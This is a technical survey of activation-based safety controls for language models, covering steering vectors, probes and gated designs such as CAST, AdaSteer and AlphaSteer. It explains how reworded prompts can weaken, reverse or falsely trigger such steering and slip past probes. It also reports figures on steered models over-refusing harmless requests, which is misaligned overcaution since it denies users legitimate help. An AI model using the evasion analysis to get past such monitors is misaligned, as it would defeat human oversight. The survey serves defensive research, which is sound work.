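# Adversarial inputs against input-conditioned steering and activation-based safety controls

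## How language models are read and steered through their activations

Activation-based safety controls measure a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a request, and act on the result. Some block the answer. Others steer the model by changing its activations as it reads the request and writes a reply, so that it is more likely to refuse. In input-conditioned steering, the strength or direction of this change depends on the activations the request produces. Whoever writes the request therefore has some influence over the control, and an adversarial input is a request written to use that influence. It may keep the control from acting, weaken or reverse the steering, or trigger the control on a harmless request.

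### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Its activations are the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and 5,120 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

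A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result to it, and the running sum of all these additions is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what one layer does to token i as two steps:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

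Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from the token itself and all earlier ones. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It then chooses one of these tokens, appends it to the text and starts again.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at a middle layer remains in the stream for later layers to use. Attention draws on the whole prompt, so any word in it can change the activations at the last token, where many controls measure them. Chat software also wraps each request in a fixed template, which places a few tokens after the user's last word. Users do not write those tokens, but their words still affect the activations there.

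### Finding a direction

Much of this work rests on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, the space whose points are all possible activation vectors. The usual way to find such a direction is difference in means. One runs the model on two sets of prompts, records the activations at the same layer and token position, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

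Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate vector for every layer and every template position after the instruction. They then tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind to find the vector that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with the least change to the model's other behaviour.

What the direction represents depends on the two sets, which researchers choose differently. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean over prompts the model answers from the mean over prompts it refuses. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) attaches typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers to the same harmless instructions, and uses the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) instead of a difference of means. It builds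 a second vector from harmful and harmless requests to recognise harmful prompts.

Some evidence supports keeping the two vectors separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. If this holds generally, a detector may be able to find that representation even when the model has stopped refusing.

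### Scoring an activation with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind as a tool for studying what each layer contributes. Its score for an activation x is

s = w · x + b

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. A control compares s with a threshold, or first squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. A direction from difference in means can also serve as a detector, if one measures how far each activation lies along it, but learned weights tend to separate the classes better. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), with 2,000 training examples and a reading at one layer, the class-mean direction scored 0.741 and the learned direction 0.806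 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that, under this formula, only the component of x along w affects the score, so moving an activation at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. An attacker's prompt therefore only has to shift that one component to get past the probe, and the thousands of other dimensions can still carry the harmful request.

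A prompt yields one activation per token, so a probe also needs a pooling rule to combine its readings into one score. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) applied probes to the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, to predict whether the answer would be harmful. On the same separation scale, taking the highest reading over the tokens scored 92.5% on average, taking the mean scored 91.3%, and using only the last token scored 72.0%. But a single stray token can produce a high maximum, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, average their probe's readings over a sliding window of tokens during training.

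It is hard to tell what a probe has learned to detect. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, a safe prompt may ask how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe partner how to kill a person. On these prompts, the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a classifier that had only the text. On prompts from other sources, the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound harmful. The probes therefore respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful, which its writer can easily change.

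### The fixed steering formula

Steering replaces an activation h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the strength. In always-on steering α is the same for every input. The related operation of ablation subtracts from each activation whatever component it has along v, leaving the rest alone. Values of α mean little across models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, gave all their refusal vectors length one and still needed α = 100 on Gemma-2-9B, 15 on Qwen-7B and 2.5 on Llama-3-8B to bring most of them close to universal refusal.

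If the steering strength α is too small, the model's behaviour does not change. If it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain why in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They analysed a simplified model mathematically and checked the predictions on eleven real ones. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then declines. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak first, which leaves a range of α where the concept is prominent and the text is still varied. Above that range, a few tokens dominate. Models normalise the residual stream before producing output, so a very large αv outweighs everything else, and the next-token probabilities end up depending on the steering vector v alone, regardless of the prompt.

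Even at a low steering strength α, the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and near α = 0 its error grows with α². The best α also varies from prompt to prompt, which is one argument for letting the strength depend on the input.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to punctuation habits. As they raised the steering coefficient α, the target behaviour typically grew stronger up to a low or moderate value and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering, compared with about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead.

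For refusal, the damage appears first in how the model treats harmless requests. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B on 200 prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind. With a direction built from safety refusals the results were:

| α | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
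| 60 | 100% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The drop from 50% to 25% on harmless requests at the weakest setting is odd for steering towards refusal, though the other ten directions tested also produced it. At stronger settings, gaining the last few points of safety on harmful requests means losing nearly all the model's usefulness on harmless ones.

### The refusal direction

The idea that one direction governs refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing each model's refusal direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions as well. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

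Later work upheld the result but found more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, adjusting a vector step by step until it had the wanted effect. They found cones of several dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, as well as directions that work independently of one another. Joad and colleagues computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Many pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet adding almost any of them moved the model along nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, though the manner of refusing differed.

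The choice of direction mattered more for removal. On a common pool of refused prompts, ablating a direction built from a mixture of all eleven kinds undid 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, while ablating most of the single-kind directions undid far fewer.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to switch safety refusals on and off in two small models, and that adding more directions hardly helped. But even five directions were too few to control refusals that a system instruction had ordered on innocent topics. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that when models reason in writing before answering, the written reasoning carries the refusal alongside the residual stream, and steering works only partly unless the model writes the reasoning again.

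Steering along a single direction is a workable way to make a model refuse harmful requests, but that direction is a less accurate description of how the model represents refusal. A control that measures or shifts activations only along that direction leaves attackers other ways around it.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker here controls only the model's input. They may know how the defence works, but they cannot change the model's weights or the detector, and they can change the activations only through the text they send. They therefore cannot use ablation, which requires access to the running model. Tampering with the steering vectors is a different attack. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can do this by altering a few words in the texts used to compute the vectors.

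A query-only attacker can only send prompts and see the model's responses. An attacker with full knowledge has copies of the model, the detector and the gate (the rule that sets the steering strength from the detector's output). This attacker can compute the activations a prompt would produce before sending it, and can use gradients to find which changes to the prompt would most affect the detector's output. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker targeting one lacks at most the detector and the gate.

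Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack, such as one from a published collection of jailbreaks, is prepared without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack targets that particular defence. An attacker with only query access can still adapt by watching which attempts fail and revising them. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic used both kinds of test, comparing probes on static jailbreak data and subjecting their systems to over 1,700 hours of human attempts. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but a low success rate on them shows only that the defence stops attacks that weren't aimed at it. That rate is a lower bound on how often a determined attacker could succeed, and static tests provide no upper bound.

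### How researchers measure success and failure

The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge rates as answered harmfully, depends on the set-up. When Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of Llama-2 7B's weights, the rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and 79.9% without it.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge. The simplest judge searches the reply for stock phrases of apology or inability. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared such a keyword judge with an independent one on 160 replies. Of the replies the keyword judge labelled refusals, 97.9% were refusals, but it caught only 57.5% of all refusals because it missed those worded differently. Agreement between the two judges fell to 50% at the highest steering strength, where the model produced repetitive noise,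 which a keyword judge counts as a failure to refuse because it contains no stock phrases.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used the majority verdict of three language models, which they instructed to mark looping or incoherent output as safe. A defence that ruins the model's text therefore scores very well. Arditi and colleagues reported two separate scores, one for refusal phrases and one from a classifier of harmful content. Different judges can reach contradictory verdicts on the same experiment.

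For this reason, any success rate should be reported alongside coherence, meaning whether the steered output is still readable text. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score coherence from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues count a steered reply as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended behaviour.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Researchers usually measure it on harmless requests that sound harmful, from XSTest or from OR-Bench, whose hard subset holds 1,319 of them. A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The two measures can differ, since a false alarm may trigger steering too weak to cause a refusal, and a model may refuse a harmless request on its own. Both depend heavily on which harmless requests researchers test. Tsatsos's probes flagged roughly a third of the alarming but benign prompts, while Cunningham and colleagues set the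 thresholds of their early classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots.

AUROC, the separation scale used above, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) notes that it does not depend on a threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing probes but a weak guide to how well a working control performs, because a control has to run at some threshold, usually one with very few false alarms. At that threshold, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* compares detectors at a matched false alarm rate and finds no advantage for the monitors over the model's own behaviour. An AUROC also describes only the prompts it was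 measured on, so a figure from ordinary harmful requests does not carry over to requests written to lower the score.

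## Ways of making steering depend on the input

Always-on steering that is strong enough to stop most jailbreaks also makes the model refuse harmless requests. When Sheng and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B this way, the defence stopped every jailbreak in their test, but the model answered only 4.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, down from 92.4%. Input-conditioned steering is meant to keep that protection without steering the model on harmless prompts.

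All the designs below fit one formula:

h' = h + s(h)

Let h be the activation the model computed and s(h) the vector the control adds to it. In always-on steering, s(h) is αv for every prompt. The other designs differ in what they measure in h, at which layer and token, and how they turn the measurement into a steering strength. Each rule also shows what a prompt's author can influence.

### CAST: an on-off gate

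Conditional Activation Steering, or CAST, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v makes refusal likelier. The condition vector c represents the kind of prompt to refuse, and a cosine test switches v on or off:

s(h) = αv if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ

s(h) = 0 otherwise

The term proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity. The cosine between h and its own projection onto c equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The test therefore measures how closely the activation lines up with c, in either direction and regardless of its length. (In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, which changes the exact values.)

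To build c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. A grid search then chose the combination of layer, threshold θ and direction of comparison (above or below θ) with the highest F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. The search must include the direction because harmful prompts sometimes score lower than harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate opens at layer 7 when the similarity falls below 0.048. They chose the strength α and the layers that receive v by hand.

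Once a prompt meets the condition, CAST adds v on every later pass through the model, so a single reading governs the rest of the response. Lee and colleagues tested this on 450 unseen harmful prompts and 500 unseen Alpaca instructions. The table gives refusal rates without and with CAST:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
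| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 13B Chat refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones with no steering at all.

If a harmless prompt falls on the right side of the threshold, s(h) = 0 and the model answers exactly as it would without the control; otherwise, the model is steered at full strength. The effect on harmless prompts therefore depends on where the threshold falls, and Lee and colleagues' test of this is easy because its harmless prompts come from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three other models, it scored 0% on both of their mathematics benchmarks, where the unsteered models had solved between 44% and 96% of the problems, but lost only 2 to 6 points on XSTest's safe prompts. They think the gate classed the mathematics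 as malicious, which is plausible because a threshold fitted to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions won't necessarily put mathematics on the harmless side.

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also replicated CAST on the same three models, with better results. It scored them on AlpacaEval, which compares a steered model's answers with the original's, so 50% means no change. Gemma-2-9B scored 50.3%, compared with 24.7% in Sheng and colleagues' replication. A gate like this is evidently sensitive to how it is fitted.

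Lee and colleagues also combine conditions in CAST by joining several condition vectors with "or", each with its own layer and threshold, so that a model refuses both hate speech and legal questions, for example. Subtracting v instead of adding it removes refusals for a chosen category. Reversing the comparison makes the gate steer exactly the prompts it would otherwise have left alone, which can confine a model to one subject. With a condition vector for health questions, the model then refuses everything else, including kinds of request absent from the training data. This worked better for subjects that differ more in meaning from the others. A model confined to hate speech refused other prompts more reliably than one confined to legal opinions.

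### Strength in proportion to the reading

When a threshold triggers steering, a prompt whose detector score barely exceeds it is steered as strongly as one whose score is far above it. Several designs instead increase the steering strength as the score rises.

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, built such a design, called ASTRA, for models that take images as well as text. Their vector v points towards harmful answers, so the control subtracts it:

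s(h) = −α · max(cos(h − h₀, v) · ‖h‖, 0) · v/‖v‖

The vector h₀ is the average activation over a large number of image and text queries. Activations tend to cluster around a point far from the origin, so they all lie at similar angles to v when measured from there, and the cosine would be nearly useless for telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. The angles of the two kinds of input differ when measured from h₀, the centre of the cluster.

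To find v, Wang, Wang and Zhang took 16 images altered to make the model comply with harmful requests. They masked random parts of each image and fitted a linear model to the effect on how readily the model complied, which identified the parts that contributed most to compliance. The vector v is the difference between the last-token activations with and without those parts, averaged over the images.

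Because of the max, an input with no component on the harmful side of h₀ receives no push, and the push never changes sign. The added vector is never longer than α‖h‖, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. ASTRA steers only the activations of generated tokens, not those of the prompt. Wang, Wang and Zhang report little loss of performance on harmless inputs. However, the push begins at the average activation, so a harmless input slightly to the harmful side of it still gets a small push.

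MERA measures distance from a boundary instead of an angle. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe it as follows. A linear classifier separates unwanted from wanted examples with a flat boundary, and the push on each token is proportional to its distance d(h) from that boundary, with a margin chosen by cross-validation:

s(h) ∝ d(h) · n

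where n is the direction at right angles to the boundary. A token deep in unwanted territory gets a larger correction than one just across the line. Their objection to MERA is that it treats the text one wants to protect as the same kind of text one wants to steer towards. This works if the target is ordinary polite language. It fails if the target is a set of refusals, because the prompts that need protecting look nothing like refusals.

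Their own design, DSAS, separates the question of when to steer from the question of how. It takes any existing steering method, which turns h into some T(h), and goes only part of the way:

s(h) = g(h) · (T(h) − h)

g(h) = σ(θ · h + b)

The gate g is a logistic probe whose sigmoid σ gives a value between 0 and 1. If the underlying method adds αv, the gated version adds g(h)αv. Each steered layer has its own gate, which scores every token separately.

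Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the probe on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups by chance, so they first reduce the activations to five principal components. They train on the average activation of each sentence because the words that make a sentence toxic aren't labelled. At inference, the probe scores single tokens, which it wasn't trained on.

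A sigmoid never reaches zero, so even harmless tokens are steered slightly. If the probe has learned nothing useful, g stays near 0.5 and every token is steered at about half strength. Another version trains the gate together with the steering and can replace the sigmoid with a ReLU. The ReLU outputs zero for negative scores, which leaves those tokens unsteered, but it sets no upper limit on steering strength for positive scores.

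Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested all this on toxic language and not on refusal. They chose each method's strength so that its error in predicting Wikipedia text rose by at most 5% and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell by at most 3%. Within that budget, the share of toxic completions was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
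| Always-on vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Same vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

DSAS improved the always-on vector on all three models. The other conditional methods were less consistent. On Gemma, the plain always-on vector reduced toxicity more than CAST, MERA or AlphaSteer did for a similar loss in ordinary performance.

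### AdaSteer: two fitted lines

AdaSteer, which Zhao and colleagues designed against jailbreaks, computes two coefficients for each prompt, one for refusal and one for compliance:

s(h) = λᵣvᵣ + λ_c v_c

λᵣ = wᵣ · pᵣ + bᵣ

λ_c = w_c · p_c + b_c

The readings pᵣ and p_c are the positions of the prompt's last-token activation along two directions. Both are measured from the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answers. The direction for pᵣ is the refusal direction, which points towards harmful prompts that the model refuses. The direction for p_c, which Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness direction, points towards harmless prompts that the model answers, so a high p_c means that the prompt looks safe.

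Zhao and colleagues based each line on a pattern they observed. Jailbreaks that lie further back along the refusal direction need stronger steering before the model refuses, so λᵣ should rise as pᵣ falls. Harmless prompts tend to lie further along the harmfulness direction than jailbreaks do, so they should get more of the compliance vector to offset the refusal vector. To fit λᵣ, they took only 5 to 15 harmful prompts that each model answered, raised the strength until it refused, and recorded the position and the strength needed. For λ_c, they did the reverse with harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused. They then adjusted the lines on a validation set that included four known jailbreak templates.

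Zhao and colleagues call this logistic regression, but the formulas are linear, so their outputs are unbounded. They clip both coefficients because extreme values can break the model's output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limits are 0.08 to 0.22 for λᵣ and −0.5 to 0.25 for λ_c. For Gemma-2-9B, they are −0.2 to 0.2 for λᵣ and −0.06 to 0.02 for λ_c. These ranges allow λ_c to be negative in both models, but λᵣ only in Gemma.

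The compliance coefficient λ_c goes below zero on all three models tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged −0.52 for jailbreaks that encode the request in a cipher, so AdaSteer subtracts the compliance vector and pushes the model further towards refusal. The refusal coefficient λᵣ goes below zero on Gemma-2, where it averaged −0.020 on XSTest's safe prompts, so AdaSteer subtracts the refusal vector. If a harmful prompt produced the same coefficient, this term would make the model less likely to refuse it than with no control. On Llama-3.1, the lower limit of 0.08 on λᵣ prevents this, but it also means that AdaSteer adds some of the refusal vector to every prompt, including harmless ones.

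The exact limits are uncertain because some of the published figures conflict. For Llama-3.1, the average λᵣ for one role-play jailbreak is listed as −0.21, well outside the range. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the fitted line gives a positive value at that position. The average λ_c for XSTest, 0.32, also exceeds its stated maximum of 0.25.

The formula has two vectors, but v_c is a multiple of vᵣ because Zhao and colleagues obtain it by projecting the harmfulness direction onto the refusal direction. AdaSteer therefore takes two measurements but steers along a single line, in the direction given by the sum of the two terms. Their ablation is consistent with this. When they replaced v_c with a reversed vᵣ, the share of harmless prompts answered changed by less than four percentage points on every model.

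AdaSteer raised the average share of prompts answered on XSTest and OKTest, two sets of safe questions that sound alarming, from 94.4% to 97.9% on Llama-3.1 and from 86.3% to 92.8% on Gemma-2. On Qwen2.5, it lowered the average from 95.0% to 91.1%. Without the compliance term, the Llama-3.1 average dropped to 74.4%.

Qwen2.5 is the weak case for AdaSteer because the model's readings hardly separate the role-play jailbreak from ordinary instructions. Along the harmfulness direction, ordinary AlpacaEval instructions averaged 39.93 and the jailbreak 39.86. The jailbreak even received more of the compliance vector than the ordinary instructions did, 0.31 against 0.16. AdaSteer still stopped 92% of static jailbreaks on Qwen2.5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and credit the validation tuning for the good results on this model, so the success seems to come more from tuning than from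 the regularities behind the method.

### AlphaSteer: a learned matrix

AlphaSteer has no threshold and no separate detector. Sheng and colleagues multiply the activation by a learned matrix Δ and add the result:

s(h) = λΔh

They want Δh to be near zero for harmless prompts and near the refusal vector r for malicious ones. They collect last-token activations from harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and find its null space, which here means the directions at right angles to all of those activations. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of h in that space. If Δ has the form Δ̃P, any linear combination of the harmless activations gives exactly zero, because P removes it before Δ̃ is applied.

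Real activations spread at least a little in almost every direction, so an exact null space would leave few directions for steering. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the eigenvalues of H_bH_bᵀ, starting from the smallest, as zero. This keeps the directions in which harmless activations are weakest, but harmless prompts still get a very small push.

For malicious prompts, they fit Δ̃ by regularised least squares, minimising

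‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖ + α‖Δ̃P‖

where the columns of H_m are activations from malicious prompts. Every column of R is the same vector r, and α here controls the penalty on large weights and not the steering strength. The problem has an exact solution, so no gradual training is necessary.

Because all the columns of R are identical, the solution simplifies. It can only produce multiples of r, so Δ = raᵀ for some vector a, and

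s(h) = λ(a · h)r

AlphaSteer is therefore closer to the other designs than its matrix suggests. It applies a linear probe that has no offset and ignores the directions in which harmless prompts' activations mainly lie, and it uses the probe's score directly as the steering strength. The least-squares fit pulls that score towards 1 on the malicious training prompts, but the formula doesn't keep it between 0 and 1 on other inputs. An activation with an unusually large component along the probe's direction a would be steered more strongly than intended, and one with a negative component would have the refusal vector subtracted.

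In Sheng and colleagues' tests, the method had little effect on performance on harmless prompts. The share of XSTest's safe prompts answered fell by 1 to 3 points across three models, accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems changed by no more than 3 points, and AlpacaEval stayed at about 48%. Average defence rates against static jailbreaks were 92% to 98%. But the mathematical guarantee covers only activations that resemble the harmless sample. A new kind of harmless prompt may have a component outside the space of that sample's activations, and the size of its push then depends on how far that component lies along a.

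### BarrierSteer: correcting each token's state

All the designs so far push along directions fixed in advance. BarrierSteer, introduced in *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), computes a new direction for each token. It uses a control barrier function, a tool from control engineering for keeping a machine such as a robot inside a safe region. The function B(h) is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. The method treats the model's activations at one layer as the path of a moving object, with u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1} as the step from the previous token's activation to the current one.

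If B is negative at the current token, BarrierSteer looks for the step u closest to u₀ that satisfies

∇B · u + αB ≥ 0

The gradient ∇B points in the direction in which the safety score rises fastest. The condition requires the step to climb towards safety at a rate proportional to the violation. Solving it gives

s(h) = max(0, −(∇B · u₀ + αB)) · ∇B/‖∇B‖²

This is the smallest correction that meets the condition. A token gets no correction if it is on the safe side, or if it is on the unsafe side but the model's own step is already climbing fast enough. The strength therefore depends on both the previous and current tokens' activations, and it has no fixed cap.

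Tran and colleagues learn B from model responses that a classifier has labelled safe or unsafe. Every token in an unsafe response gets the label "unsafe", even though much of the response may be innocuous, and this yields about 2.75 million labelled activations per model from 320 harmful behaviours. They train four small neural networks so that safe activations score above zero on all four and unsafe ones fall below zero on at least one. A smooth version of the minimum then merges the four scores:

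B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κbₖ(h))

B is never higher than the lowest of the four, so a positive B means that all four networks rate the activation as safe. The constant κ sets how closely B approximates the true minimum.

Their theorem guarantees that the corrected step keeps an activation in the safe region if it starts there, and that if it starts outside, the violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size at each step. With the default α of 0.01, the violation shrinks by at least about 1% per step. The guarantee assumes that B is smooth and that the difference between successive activations describes the model's motion well over one step.

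The most important condition is that the learned function B captures what is actually unsafe. The theorem is about the region where B is positive, and only the training data links that region to harmless text. Tran and colleagues say this and add that the result gives no strict worst-case guarantee about the generated text. If B wrongly scores an activation as safe, the theorem still holds, but the control does nothing.

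On static attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks, average success rates fell to between 0% and 1.3% on four models. Refusals on XSTest rose by 0.6 to 4 points, for example from 28.0% to 32.0% on Gemma-2-9B, and MMLU scores barely changed except for a drop of under 2 points on Ministral-8B. The one large loss of utility was on Qwen2-1.5B, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Accuracy fell just as much with α ten times smaller, and by a similar amount with always-on steering, so the strength of the correction probably didn't cause the drop.

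A larger α worsens the model's behavior on harmless prompts. On the same Qwen model, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 increased XSTest refusals from 29% to 60%. At α = 1, refusals reached 77% and MMLU fell from 56% to 38%. To test whether the computed direction mattered, Tran and colleagues also used B only to trigger a fixed steering vector. This reduced attack success much less, which suggests that the form of the correction accounts for much of the benefit.

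### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The results above on harmless prompts are hard to compare across papers, because even the unsteered models score differently. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B answered 89% of XSTest's safe prompts in Zhao and colleagues' test and 82% in Sheng and colleagues'. The benchmarks also include few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because the mathematics problems and general instructions are far from anything harmful and XSTest is small.

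In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested the gap directly. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered and generated 29 variants of each. Nineteen variants kept the harmful intent but changed the wording, language or spelling. Five kept the original's structure but asked for something harmless, and five reused its alarming words in a harmless question. They then ran always-on steering, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer on the whole set.

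Strong suppression of the harmful variants often came with refusals of the harmless ones. The damage could be severe while MMLU scores barely changed, so a control that shows no side effects on a general benchmark may still block legitimate questions about a sensitive subject. These refusals are consistent with how researchers build some of these gates. They derive CAST's condition vector, for example, by contrasting harmful requests with everyday instructions, without including harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as weapons.

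### The designs side by side

| Design | Reading | Rule for the strength | Bounds on the strength | Decisions per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on | None | Constant | Fixed at α | None |
| CAST | Cosine with a condition vector at one layer | Full strength past a threshold, otherwise zero | 0 or α | One switch per condition, which stays on once triggered |
| ASTRA | Cosine with a harmful direction, measured from the average activation | Proportional to the cosine, with a floor at zero | 0 to α‖h‖ | One per generated token |
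| MERA | Distance from a linear boundary | Proportional to the distance | Grows with the distance | One per token |
| DSAS | Logistic probe at each steered layer | Probe's probability times the full push | 0 to the full push; no ceiling in the ReLU version | One per token at each steered layer |
| AdaSteer | Positions along two directions at the last prompt token | Two straight lines, clipped | Limits set for each model; both coefficients can be negative | Two coefficients, set once per prompt |
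| AlphaSteer | Part of the activation outside the space of harmless samples | Linear in the activation | None in the formula; can be negative | One per steered layer, from the prompt's activation |
| BarrierSteer | Learned safety function, its gradient and the previous token's activation | Smallest correction that meets the safety condition | Never negative; no fixed cap | One per generated token |

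## How a change in the input can weaken or reverse steering

Rewording a prompt can make input-conditioned steering fail in three ways. In weakened steering, a harmful request gets too small a push towards refusal, or none. In reversed steering, the push points away from refusal, so the model is more likely to answer than it would be without steering. In false triggering, a harmless request gets a push meant for harmful ones, and the model refuses it or answers it badly.

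### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, a harm reading that the detector measures and a tendency to refuse. The model refuses when the tendency is above 2, and steering increases the tendency. A plain harmful request has the activation (3, 1), and two disguised versions of it have (1, 1) and (0, 1). An ordinary harmless request has (0.5, 0.5), and a harmless request on a sensitive subject has (1, 0.9). Without steering, the model answers all five.

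The table gives the tendency to refuse after steering under five rules, with refusals in bold:

| Request | Always push by 2 | Push by 2 if the reading exceeds 1.5 | Push by the reading minus 1 | Same, but never below 0 | Same, but never below 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful (3, 1) | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3** |
| Disguised (1, 1) | **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **2.2** |
| More disguised (0, 1) | **3** | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2.2** |
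| Harmless (0.5, 0.5) | **2.5** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Harmless but sensitive (1, 0.9) | **2.9** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **2.1** |

With the fixed push, the model refuses all three harmful versions, but it also refuses both harmless requests. With the threshold at 1.5, it answers the harmless requests again, but also answers both disguised harmful versions.

When the push equals the reading minus 1, the request at (0, 1) gets a push of −1, which makes refusal less likely. The model would have answered this request anyway, but it would have refused another disguised request at (0, 2.5). The same push lowers the tendency to refuse that request to 1.5, so the model answers. Reversed steering can therefore undo refusals that the model's own training would have produced, whereas weakened steering at worst leaves the model as it was without the control.

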